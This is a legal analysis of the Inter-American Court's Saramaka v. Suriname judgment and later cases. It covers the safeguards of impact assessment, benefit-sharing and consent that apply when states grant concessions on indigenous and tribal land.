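Suriname's main question was how much damage an assessment may predict before the state has to refuse a concession. The Court declined to set a level, because what is acceptable "may differ in each case", and gave only the survival limit as the guiding principle. A favourable study is necessary but never enough, because the other requirements also apply. Under the 2007 orders, the state must also take measures to "minimize" the damage to the people's social, economic and cultural survival, so officials cannot ignore the report once they have granted the concession. The Saramaka's lawyers counted these protective measures as a fourth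 safeguard.

An assessment measures damage, but the Court wrote that it should also make the Saramaka aware of the risks, so that if they accept a plan they do so "knowingly and voluntarily". Without a study, the villagers on the Upper Suriname could have guessed that loggers would cut trees, but hardly that badly built bridges would block their creeks and flood their farms. A competent study would have looked at the planned creek crossings. In 2011, while monitoring compliance, the Court recorded a complaint from the tribe's lawyers that a road project and a stone-mining concession had gone ahead without studies, leaving the Saramaka unable to evaluate the risks.

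The assessors also need the Saramaka to take part. Satellite images can show a creek, but not which families drink from it or which spirits live there. Peter Poole's evidence about the concessions was strong because he based it on a map of how the Saramaka used the land. Assessors who work without Saramaka participation are likely to repeat Strijk's mistake, even with more technical methods.

### A reasonable share of the benefits

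The Court derived benefit-sharing, which the Convention does not mention, from Article 21(2), which forbids depriving anyone of property without "just compensation". It held that owners are entitled to compensation for losing the regular use and enjoyment of their land, as well as for losing title. A concession takes some of that use and enjoyment from the Saramaka, so the Court said their right to just compensation "translates" into a right to a reasonable share of the project's benefits.

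This last step matters because compensation normally depends on what the owner has lost, while a share of benefits depends on what someone else has gained. If a careful company makes a large profit and does little harm, the Saramaka would receive little as compensation but possibly a lot as a share. If a careless company floods their farms and then goes bankrupt, a share of its profits is worth nothing, while fair compensation would be high.

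Under Article 15(2) of Convention 169, which the Court cited, the peoples concerned participate in the benefits "wherever possible" and also receive fair compensation for any damage. The Saramaka's lawyers read the judgment as requiring both. In 2008 the Court still used "just compensation" and benefit-sharing almost interchangeably and did not settle the point. The lawyers' reading is better, because it would be odd for a rule about compensation to leave people with nothing for ruined land.

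Some of the Court's other authorities for benefit-sharing are weak. It cited Article 32 of the UN declaration, but the sentence it quoted is about consent and does not mention benefits. It also quoted the UN Human Rights Committee's decision on Māori fishing in New Zealand, *Apirana Mahuika* (2000). The Committee asked there whether the minority would "continue to benefit from their traditional economy", meaning whether they could go on fishing, not whether they would get part of someone else's revenue. The clearest support came from a UN committee's recommendation that Ecuador ensure "equitable sharing of benefits" and a UN expert's call for "mutually acceptable" sharing, but neither is binding.

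The Court also applied the benefit-sharing safeguard to gold, although the Saramaka's property right does not cover it. The Saramaka must be able to "reasonably participate in the benefits" of a gold mine, which gives them more than compensation for damage such as a polluted creek.

Suriname told the Court in 2008 that the state "has to take charge" of the benefit-sharing system, so that the benefits would reach all Saramaka and not only "factions" living near a concession. This aim is not unreasonable, but the Forest Peoples Programme brief argues that Saramaka who live near a concession and ask for a share are very probably the traditional owners of that land. Under Saramaka law, the benefits from a particular place may belong to an individual, an extended family, a clan or the whole people, depending on the activity, its effects and its location.

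The Court held that the state may not determine the beneficiaries unilaterally. In paragraph 25 it said that they must be determined "in consultation with" the Saramaka, and in paragraph 27 that the Saramaka must resolve all issues concerning the beneficiaries. The two statements are consistent if the state and the Saramaka jointly design the law on benefit-sharing, while the Saramaka alone decide who gets what from each project. The Saramaka also have the right to settle any disputes among themselves by custom.

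The Court required the Saramaka's share of the benefits to be "reasonable", but it set no percentage or minimum and did not say whether to calculate the share from revenue, profit or the fees that the state collects. People could therefore defend either one per cent of a company's profits or thirty per cent of its sales as reasonable. The Court also gave no procedure for when the two sides cannot agree, apart from its general order that the Saramaka must have effective legal remedies.

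The lawyers proposed principles to fill this gap. They said the valuation should include lost food, fuel and shelter, non-economic losses such as damage to spiritual life and cultural identity, and the carbon stored in the trees, which can be traded. The Saramaka should take part in deciding the benefits of each project, and where a project needs their consent, that consent should also cover the terms of sharing. In 2008 the Court quoted the request for case-by-case participation but did not rule on it separately.

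They also asked for equal treatment, citing a draft mining law that the government had sent to parliament in April 2007, about five weeks before the Court's hearing. The draft required miners to negotiate compensation for damage. If the talks failed, other claimants could ask a judge to fix the amount, but indigenous and tribal peoples could only turn to the executive, whose decision would be binding. The official explanation was that traditional rights "do not lend themselves to the normal court procedure". The government that had granted the mining right would therefore also have decided what the Saramaka received for it. The lawyers argued that the new rules must not give the Saramaka less protection than others have. Equal treatment would let an independent judge set the amount, but the judge would still have no formula for doing so.

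### What the Saramaka received

The only sums in the judgment are reparations for past violations, and they do not establish what a reasonable share would have been. They are still relevant to benefit-sharing because the violations included taking timber without sharing any of the proceeds.

The Saramaka's lawyers asked for the market value of the timber the companies had cut and for compensation for the damage to the forest. Suriname replied that the Saramaka had proved no damage. The Court awarded US$75,000 for material damage, covering both the timber and the harm to the land. This works out to US$18,750 for each of the four logging concessions the Court could identify.

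The judges wrote that they had set the amount "on equitable grounds" and showed no calculation. They did not state how much timber the companies had removed or what it was worth, so readers cannot tell from the judgment what fraction of the market value the Saramaka received. Courts often estimate losses they cannot calculate, but these judges had the government's forestry statistics and had just held that the timber belonged to the Saramaka. An owner whose goods were sold by someone else would normally expect to receive their value, or at least an explanation of why the award is lower.

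The Court awarded eight times as much, US$600,000, for immaterial damage. This covered harm to the Saramaka's spiritual connection with their territory, their distress during the long struggle for recognition, and their frustration with a legal system that did not protect them. The judges mentioned environmental destruction here too, so the two awards partly overlap.

The awards total US$675,000. Divided among about 30,000 people, the Court's estimate of the population, this is US$22.50 each, of which US$2.50 is for the timber and other material damage. The Court's lowest and highest population estimates, 25,000 and 34,482, give US$27.00 and US$19.58 each. Richard Price's higher figures, 55,000 in *Saramaka People v Suriname* and 115,000 in 2018, give about US$12.27 and US$5.87. Price's figures are less suitable for a 2007 judgment, but the sum per person is small for any plausible population.

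The whole amount had to go into the development fund rather than to individual Saramaka. A committee of three would decide how to carry out the projects. The Saramaka and the state would each appoint one member and choose the third together. The fund was to pay for services such as schooling, health care and drinking water, which many governments provide to their citizens without a court order.

### One concession, step by step

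Suppose that a timber company applies for a concession on a few thousand hectares along a tributary of the Suriname River, in forest that belongs to two Saramaka clans. Suppose also that the state has already marked out the territory and granted the Saramaka title to it. Until it has done so, a refusal ends the matter under the Court's interim order, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso del Pueblo Saramaka vs. Surinam* (2008), the Spanish version of the interpretation judgment, repeats. With title in place, the application would go through these steps:

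1. The ministry considers whether the law allows the concession and whether the country needs it. The Court wrote in 2008 that a state may restrict property only in "very specific, exceptional circumstances", so the company's wish to make money is not enough. The Saramaka may think that the country can do without this timber, but the ministry makes the first judgment. It can say yes against their wishes here, if it can defend the decision in court later.

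2. The ministry informs the Saramaka before it promises the company anything. They choose two captains and a woman whose gardens lie beside the tributary to represent them. The ministry would have preferred to deal with the Gaa'man, but it has no say in this.

3. Independent assessors study the area with the help of people who hunt and farm there. They find that the planned road would cross eleven creeks, and that an older concession upstream has already muddied the water. They count both effects together and explain the results at village meetings in the Saramaka language.

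4. The ministry and the representatives discuss the findings. The company offers to move the road, build better bridges and spare the trees that the Saramaka use for canoes. The representatives still refuse, because the two clans would lose their best hunting ground for years, and they give this reason to the ministry. If the ministry has negotiated in good faith, it has done its duty and may continue without an agreement.

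5. The ministry decides whether the project is large enough, and its impact serious enough, to require consent. If so, the refusal is final. If the ministry classifies the project as a smaller one, it can again say yes against the people's wishes. The Saramaka can dispute the classification, but it is the ministry that makes it in the first place.

6. The ministry compares the assessment with the survival limit and with its duty to prevent significant damage. If the clans would lose their drinking water, it has to refuse the concession or change the plan until they would not. If it concludes that the remaining harm is tolerable, it can say yes, although the people who would live with the harm disagree.

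7. The two sides negotiate a share of the benefits. The Saramaka ask for a fifth of the timber's sale price, and the ministry offers a twentieth. Since the Court has set no formula, the ministry may settle on its own figure and call it reasonable, subject to review by a judge. How the money is divided between the two clans is for the Saramaka to decide.

8. The ministry grants the concession, with conditions on the road and the bridges. The Saramaka can now ask a Surinamese court to cancel it because the ministry misjudged the need, the size, the harm or the share. Unless the judge suspends the concession in the meantime, the company can start cutting while they wait for the ruling.

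## When must the state obtain consent?

Three separate rules in the judgment limit what the state may do against the Saramaka's wishes, and people often confuse them. First, the state must obtain their consent to large projects with a major impact. In the invented timber case, the two clans' refusal would have stopped the concession if the ministry had classed the project as large. Second, the state may not deny the Saramaka's survival as a people, whatever the size of the project. Third, until it has given them title to their territory, it needs their consent to anything that affects the land.

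### How large is a large project?

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has used three different wordings to describe the projects that require free, prior and informed consent. Paragraph 134 of its 2007 judgment refers to large-scale projects "that would have a major impact within Saramaka territory". Paragraph 137 refers to major plans that "may have a profound impact" on the people's property rights "to a large part of their territory". The Spanish version of the 2008 interpretation judgment refers to large-scale plans that could affect the integrity of the people's lands and natural resources.

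These differences could decide a case. Suppose a mine poisons one valley and leaves the rest of the territory alone. The impact is surely major, so the state needs consent under paragraph 134, but under paragraph 137 a government could reply that one valley is not a large part of the territory. But paragraph 137 requires showing only what a project may do, which is easier to prove than what it would do. The 2008 wording is the widest. The Court had already defined every development plan as an activity that may affect the integrity of land and resources, so if the same phrase identifies the plans that need consent, only their scale distinguishes them from other plans. The judges probably did not mean to lower the threshold, because they cited the 2007 paragraphs as their source, but a lawyer for the Saramaka could quote the 2008 sentence to argue for a lower one.

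None of the versions specifies a number of hectares or of people affected. The judges also did not apply the test to the facts, so the case gives no example of a project that requires consent or of one that does not. They did not need to ask whether Suriname should have obtained the Saramaka's consent to the logging, because they had found that it had not even consulted them, and no large-scale mining had taken place.

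It is also unclear whether a "large part" should be measured against the Saramaka's original territory or the land that remains. In 2008 the Saramaka's lawyers told the Court, in the Forest Peoples Programme brief, that their clients had lost about half of their traditional territory to the Afobaka dam and that loggers had severely degraded another tenth. A project covering a tenth of the original territory would cover about a fifth of the land that remained after the dam. The remaining land seems the better measure, because it is what the Saramaka now have to live on.

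The Court took its reason for a threshold from Rodolfo Stavenhagen, then the UN special rapporteur on indigenous people. He had written that large projects bring profound changes that the authorities in charge often do not understand, much less foresee. The effects he listed included eviction, pollution, the breakdown of communities and sometimes violence. Part of the argument is that officials who cannot foresee the harm are in a poor position to decide that it is acceptable. This also applies to smaller projects, since nobody in the ministry seems to have foreseen how a few bad bridges would affect the creeks.

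Another authority the Court cited supports its rule less well than the Court suggested. In 2003 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination told Ecuador that "merely consulting" indigenous communities before exploiting the subsoil of their land was not enough, and recommended that the state seek their consent. This recommendation was broader than the Court's rule because it set no minimum project size, but weaker because the state could follow it without obtaining consent.

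### What does "survival" mean?

The survival limit applies to projects of every size. In its request for interpretation, Suriname asked how much impact was acceptable and warned that an unbalanced answer could obstruct its development. According to the Forest Peoples Programme brief, Suriname distinguished impacts that denied the people's survival, which would rule out a concession, from those with "only minor effects", which would allow one. These two classes leave out most of the cases people are likely to dispute, such as a mine that ruins fishing for three villages for a generation.

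In a different dispute, Suriname treated survival as meaning only that people stay alive. The Kalina and Lokono, two indigenous peoples of Suriname, had complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. In March 2008 the state answered, citing paragraph 128 of the Saramaka judgment, that the mining in question did not "endanger the life of the victims". The Saramaka's lawyers objected that a state may never take people's lives for a mine, so the survival limit would add nothing if it meant only this.

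The lawyers based their own definition on the people's relationships with their land. They argued that significant harm to even one aspect of these relationships could endanger the people's survival. The Commission also rejected the narrow reading. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the Commission thought the state had to take "all the appropriate measures" to ensure that the Saramaka's relationship with their land or culture continued.

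The Court explained in paragraph 37 that survival means the ability of the Saramaka to preserve their special relationship with the territory, so that they can continue their traditional way of life. This includes their identity, social structure, economic system, customs and beliefs. The state would almost certainly breach the limit if it moved every Saramaka to a housing estate on the coast, even if nobody died. The Court's Spanish text uses the word *subsistencia*, which can mean both continued existence and livelihood.

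The definition is broad, but the test is still strict. The Court told Suriname to ask whether the impact would "deny the ability" of the Saramaka to survive as a tribal people, and a great deal of damage could fall short of that. The Court did not adopt the lawyers' standard of significant harm to one aspect of the relationship.

The loss of one clan's land would be a hard case, but the Saramaka would have the better argument. If a project destroyed all of one clan's forest, a government could say that the people had survived because the other eleven clans still had their land. But the clan's members would then depend on land that belongs to others, and landholding by clans is the core of the Saramaka's social structure, which the Court expressly included in its definition of survival.

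### Could the Saramaka consent to crossing the limit?

The Court did not say whether a project that would end the Saramaka's life in the forest would be lawful if they accepted a company's offer of money and good farmland elsewhere.

On the judgment's text, it seems that the state may not deny the Saramaka people's survival even with their consent. Paragraph 128 allows the state to restrict their property "only when" it meets the general conditions and "additionally" does not deny their survival, and the Court made no exception for consent. Even the Saramaka's lawyers did not treat consent as decisive, calling it a "highly important and persuasive" factor among others.

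James Anaya, who succeeded Stavenhagen as special rapporteur in 2008, took a similar view. In *Extractive Industries and Indigenous Peoples*, Anaya (2013) wrote that consent is not "a free-standing device of legitimation". It legitimates a project only if the terms are just and protect the people's rights. The project can then be presumed to infringe no rights, unless evidence shows otherwise.

The opposing argument is that the limit restrains only the state. If the Saramaka freely choose the project, the state is arguably not restricting their property, because they are deciding how to use it. The Court read Article 21 as protecting their right to "freely determine" their development. Surinamers on the coast may give up farming and move to the city, and a rule that forbade the Saramaka to leave the forest would hold them to a way of life in order to protect it. The Saramaka's lawyers made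 a related point against Suriname, arguing that no other society on earth is limited by law to "traditional activities".

Saramaka law complicates this argument. Since no clan may sell its land, no captain or single clan could validly agree to lose any of it permanently. All twelve clans together might be able to, but the testimony in the judgment does not settle this. The Court requires consent that accords with the people's customs and traditions, so it is hard to see how consent forbidden by those customs could count. Many of the people who would lose the territory are also not yet born. Captain Cesar Adjako told the judges, "When we cut trees, we think about our children," and went on to mention grandchildren and future generations.

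The most defensible reading is probably that the Saramaka may agree to great changes in how they live, including serious damage to part of their land, but that the state may not rely on their agreement to a project that would end them as a people. This is because a later generation can try to reverse a bad agreement only if the Saramaka still exist as a people.

### Consent until the land is titled

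The Court's broadest consent rule is in its orders rather than its analysis of concessions. Until Suriname has marked out the territory and granted title, paragraph 194(a) bars it from acts that might affect the "existence, value, use or enjoyment" of the land, unless the Saramaka consent. The rule has no size threshold. One small gold-mining permit would probably trigger it, since the mining would at least muddy a creek.

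The order also covers third parties who act with the state's "acquiescence or its tolerance". A government that knows about illegal gold miners and does not stop them could therefore breach the order even if it issued no permits.

The state has to review concessions that existed before the judgment, but it does not have to ask the Saramaka whether they want these concessions to continue. It is unclear whether a logger with an old permit may keep cutting during the review. An order merely to review his permit suggests that he may, but the ban on tolerating harm suggests otherwise.

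Under the consent rule before titling, gaining title weakens the Saramaka's control over small projects, although title is supposed to make them more secure. Before the state grants title, they can stop a fifty-hectare gold concession by refusing consent. Afterwards, the ministry must consult them but can grant the concession without their agreement, provided that it meets the safeguards and the general conditions for restricting property.

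The 2008 judgment does not change this result. Suriname claimed that it could grant concessions once it met the three safeguards. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights replied in paragraphs 54 and 55 that the state must comply with the Convention whenever it issues a concession, and then quoted the order on consent before titling. It did not explain how the safeguards and the order fit together. The Saramaka's lawyers had explained this in a footnote to their brief, which said that the safeguards apply only once the state has settled the people's territorial rights. The Court's answer is consistent with this, and it did not permit Suriname to substitute the safeguards for consent before then.

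The result is less strange if one sees the order as a remedy for a breach. Suriname had never drawn the boundary, so the parties could not be sure which concessions lay inside it, and the state cannot give back a forest that has been cut down. Judges often freeze a disputed asset for the same reason. The order also gives the government a reason to finish the titling if it wants to grant concessions. The Saramaka have reason not to delay it either, because title would give them a fixed boundary and a right that does not depend on one court's supervision.

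*Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples* (Anaya, 2009) criticised some states for consulting indigenous peoples about mines and dams only where domestic law already recognised the land as theirs. The Saramaka judgment reverses this practice, because under it the state's obligations are greatest towards the people whose land it has not yet recognised.

Suriname could avoid the drop in protection by including a right to refuse small projects in the law that grants title, because the Convention sets minimum protections, which a state may exceed. The Saramaka could ask for this right, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in paragraph 48 of its 2008 judgment that the state and the Saramaka must jointly determine the content of the legislation on Saramaka territory.

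### The UN Declaration and Convention 169

The Court's threshold depends on the size and impact of a project. Other international texts on consent mostly start from the kind of harm.

| Provision | What it covers | If the people refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Saramaka judgment, paragraph 134 | Large-scale projects with a major impact | The project may not go ahead |
| UN Declaration, Article 10 | Relocation of a people from its land | The relocation may not go ahead |
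| UN Declaration, Article 29 | Storage or disposal of hazardous materials on its land | The materials may not go there |
| UN Declaration, Article 32 | Any project affecting its land or resources | The state must have tried to obtain consent, and lawyers disagree about what follows |
| Convention 169, Article 16 | Relocation, as an exceptional measure | The state may still relocate the people after a procedure in national law that lets them be represented |

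Officials find it harder to misclassify a project under Articles 10 and 29 than under the Court's threshold, because a village either has to move or does not. A project that moves a village of a hundred people needs consent under Article 10, even though it might not count as large-scale in the Court's sense. Article 10 does not require consent for a mine that moves nobody but leaves the villages surrounded by ruined forest, whereas the Court's threshold does if the mine is big enough.

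Article 32 has the widest scope. Read strictly, its duty to consult "in order to obtain" consent only requires the state to seek consent. Article 10 supports this reading because it flatly prohibits relocation without consent, and the drafters could have used the same wording for projects in general.

The 1989 Convention 169 is the most permissive on relocation. The state must first seek the people's free and informed consent, but if it cannot obtain consent, an inquiry or similar procedure can take its place. For other projects, Article 6 requires consultation "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". Suriname has not ratified the convention, and the Declaration is not a treaty. The Court's threshold therefore matters more to the Saramaka than it would to a people who could rely on a binding text.

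### Is consent a veto?

Much of the debate about consent has been about the word "veto". Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States were the only states to vote against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, with 143 in favour and 11 abstaining. All four objected that its wording on consent could give indigenous peoples a veto. They have since endorsed it, but when the United States did so in 2010, it said it understood consent to mean meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, not necessarily their agreement.

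The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination takes nearly the opposite position. According to the Forest Peoples Programme brief, it has repeatedly affirmed that states should take decisions directly relating to indigenous peoples' rights only with those peoples' informed consent. It has applied this to logging, dams, plantations and nature reserves as well as mining. In 2006 it recommended that Guyana seek indigenous communities' consent before authorising any mining that might threaten the environment where they live. The Saramaka's lawyers asked the Court for much the same thing in 2007.

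In 2009 Anaya proposed a sliding scale between these positions. Consent should always be an aim of consultation, but how much a refusal counts depends on what is at stake. If a measure has a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory, there is a strong presumption that it should not proceed without their consent. In some contexts the presumption "may harden into a prohibition". He cited relocation and toxic waste as examples from the Declaration, along with the Saramaka threshold.

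Anaya denied that this amounts to a general veto, and regretted that so many people discussed consent in those terms. In his view, both principles are meant to prevent either side from imposing its will, and Indigenous peoples may not impose theirs when the state acts "legitimately and faithfully in the public interest". The disagreement then becomes whether the state is acting in the public interest, and a government that wants a mine will nearly always believe that it is.

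By 2013 Anaya had become stricter about extraction. He held that any extractive project within indigenous territory generally requires consent, with two narrow exceptions. The first is for projects that would not substantially affect the people's rights, which he thought was "perhaps mostly a theoretical possibility" because mining and drilling are so invasive. The second is for projects that limit those rights only as far as human rights law permits. The state must prove that an exception applies, and an impartial court must be able to review the state's decision. Commercial interests and the wish to raise revenue are not valid reasons for limiting rights.

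He based this on an idea that also appears in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples*, where he described consultation and consent as safeguards for other rights. Almost any mine on indigenous land affects some right to property, culture or health, so nearly all mines there require these safeguards. He added that a people that clearly opposes a project may decline to be consulted about it. The state has then met its duty to consult, but it must treat the people's decision not to take part as a refusal of consent.

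Anaya's later position protects the Saramaka more than the Court's does on small projects, because the state has to justify itself to a judge whenever they refuse. On large projects it could protect them less. The Court stated no exception to the consent rule in paragraph 134, but Anaya's second exception would in principle let a government build a huge mine without consent if it proved that the mine was necessary and proportionate. He thought this would generally be difficult to prove.

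Joffe argues in *"Veto" and "Consent"* that the two words differ significantly. One difference is that "veto" suggests an arbitrary power to block what others have decided, while consent in these texts belongs to people whose own land or rights are at stake. The distinction matters for how a government presents the issue to its voters. But if the Saramaka refuse a large project, it is not allowed to go ahead, whichever word is used. They have no veto, under any definition, over a small project on titled land.

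### Four projects

Suppose that the state has granted title to the territory, and that it receives four proposals.

The smallest project is a gold concession along fifty hectares of one creek. Because it is not large-scale, the state must consult the Saramaka but does not need their consent. If they refuse, the state must still show that the concession is necessary and proportionate. Their lawyers argued in 2008 that a concession without consent is not strictly necessary if a site of similar quality is available elsewhere, and that the state should consider helping the Saramaka do the work themselves. The case is harder if mercury from the creek reaches the main river, because paragraph 134 seems to require consent only when a project is both large-scale and has a major impact, and this one would be small with a major impact. The Saramaka could rely on the Court's remark in 2008 that the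 need for consent depends on the level of impact.

Under paragraph 134, the state would need consent for a large mine with an open pit, a road and a pond for cyanide waste on four per cent of the territory. Polluted water and the new road would affect far more land than the pit, which would weaken any argument under paragraph 137 that four per cent is not a large part. If the waste pond counts as storage of hazardous material, Article 29 of the Declaration also calls for consent, whatever the size of the mine. Even if the Saramaka agree, the state must still complete the impact assessment, share the benefits and respect the survival limit.

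The state would need consent for a dam that would flood nine villages, under each of the Court's wordings and under Article 10. Under Convention 169 it could hold an inquiry and build the dam over the people's objections, so the judgment protects the Saramaka better. The survival limit is also a serious obstacle, because the Saramaka have already lost so much land to Afobaka. If the water covered the whole forest of one or more clans, the limit might bar the project even if the people agreed to it.

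The dam example is partly based on fact. In 2007, the Saramaka's lawyers told the Court that Suriname planned to raise the level of the Afobaka dam to generate more power, and that this would presumably force more Saramaka to move. The Saramaka had complained to the domestic authorities in 2003. The judges left the issue out of the case, along with the other evidence about the dam.

The last proposal is for ten small gold concessions along one river, which the ministry would grant one by one over ten years. None of them needs consent on its own, but together they may do as much harm as the large mine. The Saramaka's lawyers argued that the state should consider the combined effect of small projects when deciding whether it needs consent. The Court accepted that assessments must cover cumulative effects, but it connected this to the survival limit and did not say that small projects can together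 count as a large one.

If the lawyers are right, the ministry needs consent for the first concession if it already plans the other nine. If it really has no such plan, it needs consent only once the total becomes large, perhaps at the fifth or sixth. By then the Saramaka have lost much of the river without ever having had the right to refuse. If the lawyers are wrong, the Saramaka can refuse none of the ten, and the state has to stop only when the next concession would deny their survival.

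Before the state titles the land, all four proposals would need the Saramaka's consent. The ministry would gain nothing by splitting a mine into ten pieces, because the Saramaka could refuse each one.

### Who decides that a project is large enough?

The Court did not say who decides whether a project crosses the consent threshold, so the ministry that handles the application makes the first decision. If the ministry wrongly classes a small project as large, it has to negotiate for longer and may lose the project, but if it wrongly classes a large project as small, the Saramaka lose their right to refuse. Officials are likely to make the second mistake more often because only the first harms them. The district commissioner's reliance on a lack of reported sacred sites shows how this can happen.

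Letting the Saramaka decide which projects are large would create the opposite problem, because they could call every unwelcome project large and the threshold would have no effect. Supporters of consent for every project would accept that result, but the Court did not adopt that rule.

Independent assessors can estimate how many creeks a mine would pollute and how many families drink from them. But deciding whether that impact is "major" means judging how much loss a people should have to accept, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

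A judge could settle disputes, as Anaya proposed, but the outcome would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. The Saramaka's lawyers argued that the state must bear it, and that judges should not grant the state a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that international courts often allow national authorities. They pointed out that the UN Human Rights Committee had refused this leeway in its first case about Sami reindeer herders in Finland. The Court did not rule on the point in 2008.

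The law on consultation and consent that the Court ordered Suriname to pass could define the threshold in terms that are easier to check, such as the number of households or the share of a clan's forest affected. It could count related concessions together. It could also require consent for every project until a judge rules that the project is too small to need it, so that the company would have to wait for the ruling before starting work.

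## How have later judgments changed the safeguards?

In 2008 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights left open who has to prove what when a people disputes a concession. It answered part of that question in *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), where it held that the state, rather than the people, has to prove whether the state respected every aspect of the right to consultation. The Court has kept to this rule since, for instance in *Caso Pueblos Rama y Kriol, Comunidad Negra Creole Indígena de Bluefields* (2024), a judgment about a planned canal across Nicaragua.

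Outside the Americas, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted the Saramaka test in its *Endorois* decision against Kenya.

### What counts as good faith

The Sarayaku are a Kichwa people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1996 Ecuador signed a contract that opened much of their land to oil exploration, and a foreign company ran seismic tests there in 2002 and 2003. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ecuador*, nobody had consulted the Sarayaku, and the company placed more than 1,400 kg of high-grade explosives on their territory. The Court found that Ecuador had violated their rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity, and had put their lives at grave risk.

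The *Sarayaku* judgment made the consultation safeguard stricter. In the Saramaka case, the Court had required good faith without explaining how to recognise it. In *Sarayaku*, it named practices incompatible with good faith, such as coercing people, corrupting community leaders, setting up rival leaders and negotiating with individual members. It also held that a state may not delegate the consultation to a company, especially not to the company that wants to extract the oil. A judge can check for these things, but would still find it hard to catch a ministry that holds orderly meetings with the right people and never intends to change its plan.

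The rule on proof covers only the consultation. The Court did not say that the state must also prove that a project is too small to need consent.

The Sarayaku had opposed the exploration for years, but the Court did not say whether their opposition was binding. It ordered Ecuador to deal with the explosives and to consult the Sarayaku before any future extraction. Ecuador had ended the oil contract in 2010, so the judges did not have to decide whether the project could continue against the people's wishes.

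### Old concessions, nature reserves and companies

The next major case, *Kaliña and Lokono Peoples v. Suriname* (2015), was about two indigenous peoples on the Lower Marowijne River. In 1997 the mining company Suralco began extracting bauxite, the ore of aluminium, from 100 to 144 hectares of their traditional territory. The site lay inside the Wane Kreek Nature Reserve, which the state had created to protect nine unique ecosystems. The state had met none of the three safeguards.

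Suralco's concession dated from 1958 and ran until 2033. The Court had no power to judge the grant, since Suriname accepted its jurisdiction only in 1987. But it held that the state should have consulted the peoples before extraction began, because by then the company had determined exactly where it would dig. In 2007 the Court had only told Suriname to review old concessions. The later judgment clarifies that a government cannot rely on a decades-old permit to skip the safeguards when a company opens a new mine under it.

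In the same passage, the Court was explaining what it could still require after a grant that it could not judge. A government that quoted the passage to argue that consultation can always wait until extraction would be misreading it. In *Punta Piedra*, a case about a Garífuna community decided a few weeks earlier, the Court criticised Honduras for rules that required consultation only before exploitation, and held that the state must consult before exploration.

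Suriname also argued that it had no need to consult because the nearest indigenous village, Alfonsdorp, was about 6.3 km from the mine. Strijk, the district commissioner in the Saramaka case, had reasoned similarly. The judges replied that the duty to consult applies to any extraction plan within the territory. People in the area said that explosions had driven off the animals, the streams had become contaminated, and many traditional plants had stopped growing. When the judges visited in 2015, they found the landscape radically altered, although the state had forecast that the mined areas would be rehabilitated that August.

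The first environmental study came in 2005, eight years after mining began. A consultant wrote it for BHP Billiton, by then Suralco's partner, without the participation of the Kaliña and Lokono and with no sign of state supervision. It found considerable damage and recommended that the companies leave the reserve. A study paid for by a company can therefore reach conclusions against the company's interests, but this one came far too late to prevent the damage it found. The Court held that Suriname had failed to ensure an independent assessment before the mining and had not supervised the later study. It did not say whether a company may ever pay the assessors. In the Nicaraguan case, the Commission noted that the canal company had sponsored the consultant, but nobody developed the argument, and the Court declined to examine it.

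Suriname argued that the two peoples had benefited from the mine because they could use its road to transport their timber. The Court answered that the road was part of the project that had damaged their resources, not a "direct, mutually-agreed benefit". This is stricter than the 2007 judgment, which called for a reasonable share of the benefits but did not say that the people must agree to its form. A state can no longer count incidental gains from a project as benefit-sharing. The Court still did not set a percentage or a method for calculating one.

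Private companies had done the damage, and the Court pointed to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which businesses should respect human rights and address the harm they cause. But only states can be defendants before the Court, so it found that Suriname had violated the Convention by failing to protect the land from third parties and made no such finding against Suralco or BHP Billiton. The ruling therefore clarifies what a government must make companies do, but if the government does nothing, the people affected still cannot bring a claim against the company before the Court.

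The Kaliña and Lokono case also extended the participation safeguard to nature reserves. The judges held that the two peoples had no right to run the reserves alone, but that Suriname had to guarantee their access, their participation in conservation and a share in the benefits. The Court based this partly on Article 23 of the Convention, the right to take part in public affairs, whereas the Saramaka judgment had derived participation from the right to property. Under Article 23, a people can arguably demand a say in decisions about its territory without first proving that it owns what a project would harm.

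One later ruling loosened the duty to consult a little. In *Lhaka Honhat* (2020), brought by indigenous communities in Argentina, the Court held that the state need not consult them every time it maintains or improves existing public works. Few people would want a formal consultation over minor road repairs, but a government could also describe widening a forest track for logging lorries as an improvement.

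### When a signature is not consent

Governments that know they must consult may still try to collect signatures without giving people a real choice. Two recent judgments deal with this problem.

The first was about the Fénix nickel mine in northern Guatemala, on land of the Maya Q'eqchi' community of Agua Caliente. The government had permitted the huge mine almost two decades earlier, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2023). The official summary of *Caso Comunidad Indígena Maya Q’eqchi’ Agua Caliente Vs Guatemala* (2023) reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found Guatemala had neither titled the community's land properly nor held an adequate prior consultation. State and indigenous authorities had reached agreements about the mine, but these did not repair the violation. In their concurring opinion, *Voto concurrente de los jueces Eduardo Ferrer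 Mac-Gregor Poisot y Rodrigo Mudrovitsch* (2023), Judges Ferrer Mac-Gregor Poisot and Mudrovitsch called the ruling a step forward on the state's duties in consultation.

The ruling also clarified the duty to inform by linking the right to information to a people's language. A year later, the Court wrote that information in that language may be essential to informed participation.

The Nicaraguan case shows much more fully how an apparent consent can come about. Nicaragua wanted a canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and about half of its route would have directly affected the lands of the Rama and Kriol peoples and of the Black Creole community of Bluefields. Parliament authorised the project in 2012 and granted the concession in 2013. The government began to consult the Rama and Kriol only afterwards and never consulted the Bluefields community.

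The Rama and Kriol territorial government drew up guidelines for the consultation. It wanted legal and technical advice throughout, and the UN human rights office as an independent observer. The plan the two governments adopted left out the technical advisers, shortened the timetable and made a bishop the observer. In February and March 2015 officials visited the nine communities for one or two days each, showed videos and held group exercises. The impact study was not yet available, and the officials do not seem to have mentioned that the project would need a lease of 263 square kilometres of communal land.

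In January 2016 some members of the territorial government signed a record authorising a consent agreement. According to testimony the Court accepted, officials kept other members from taking part, and there were reports of pressure and a refusal to allow legal advice. The agreement followed in May. Nicaragua later produced minutes from March 2016 in which the communities appeared to approve it.

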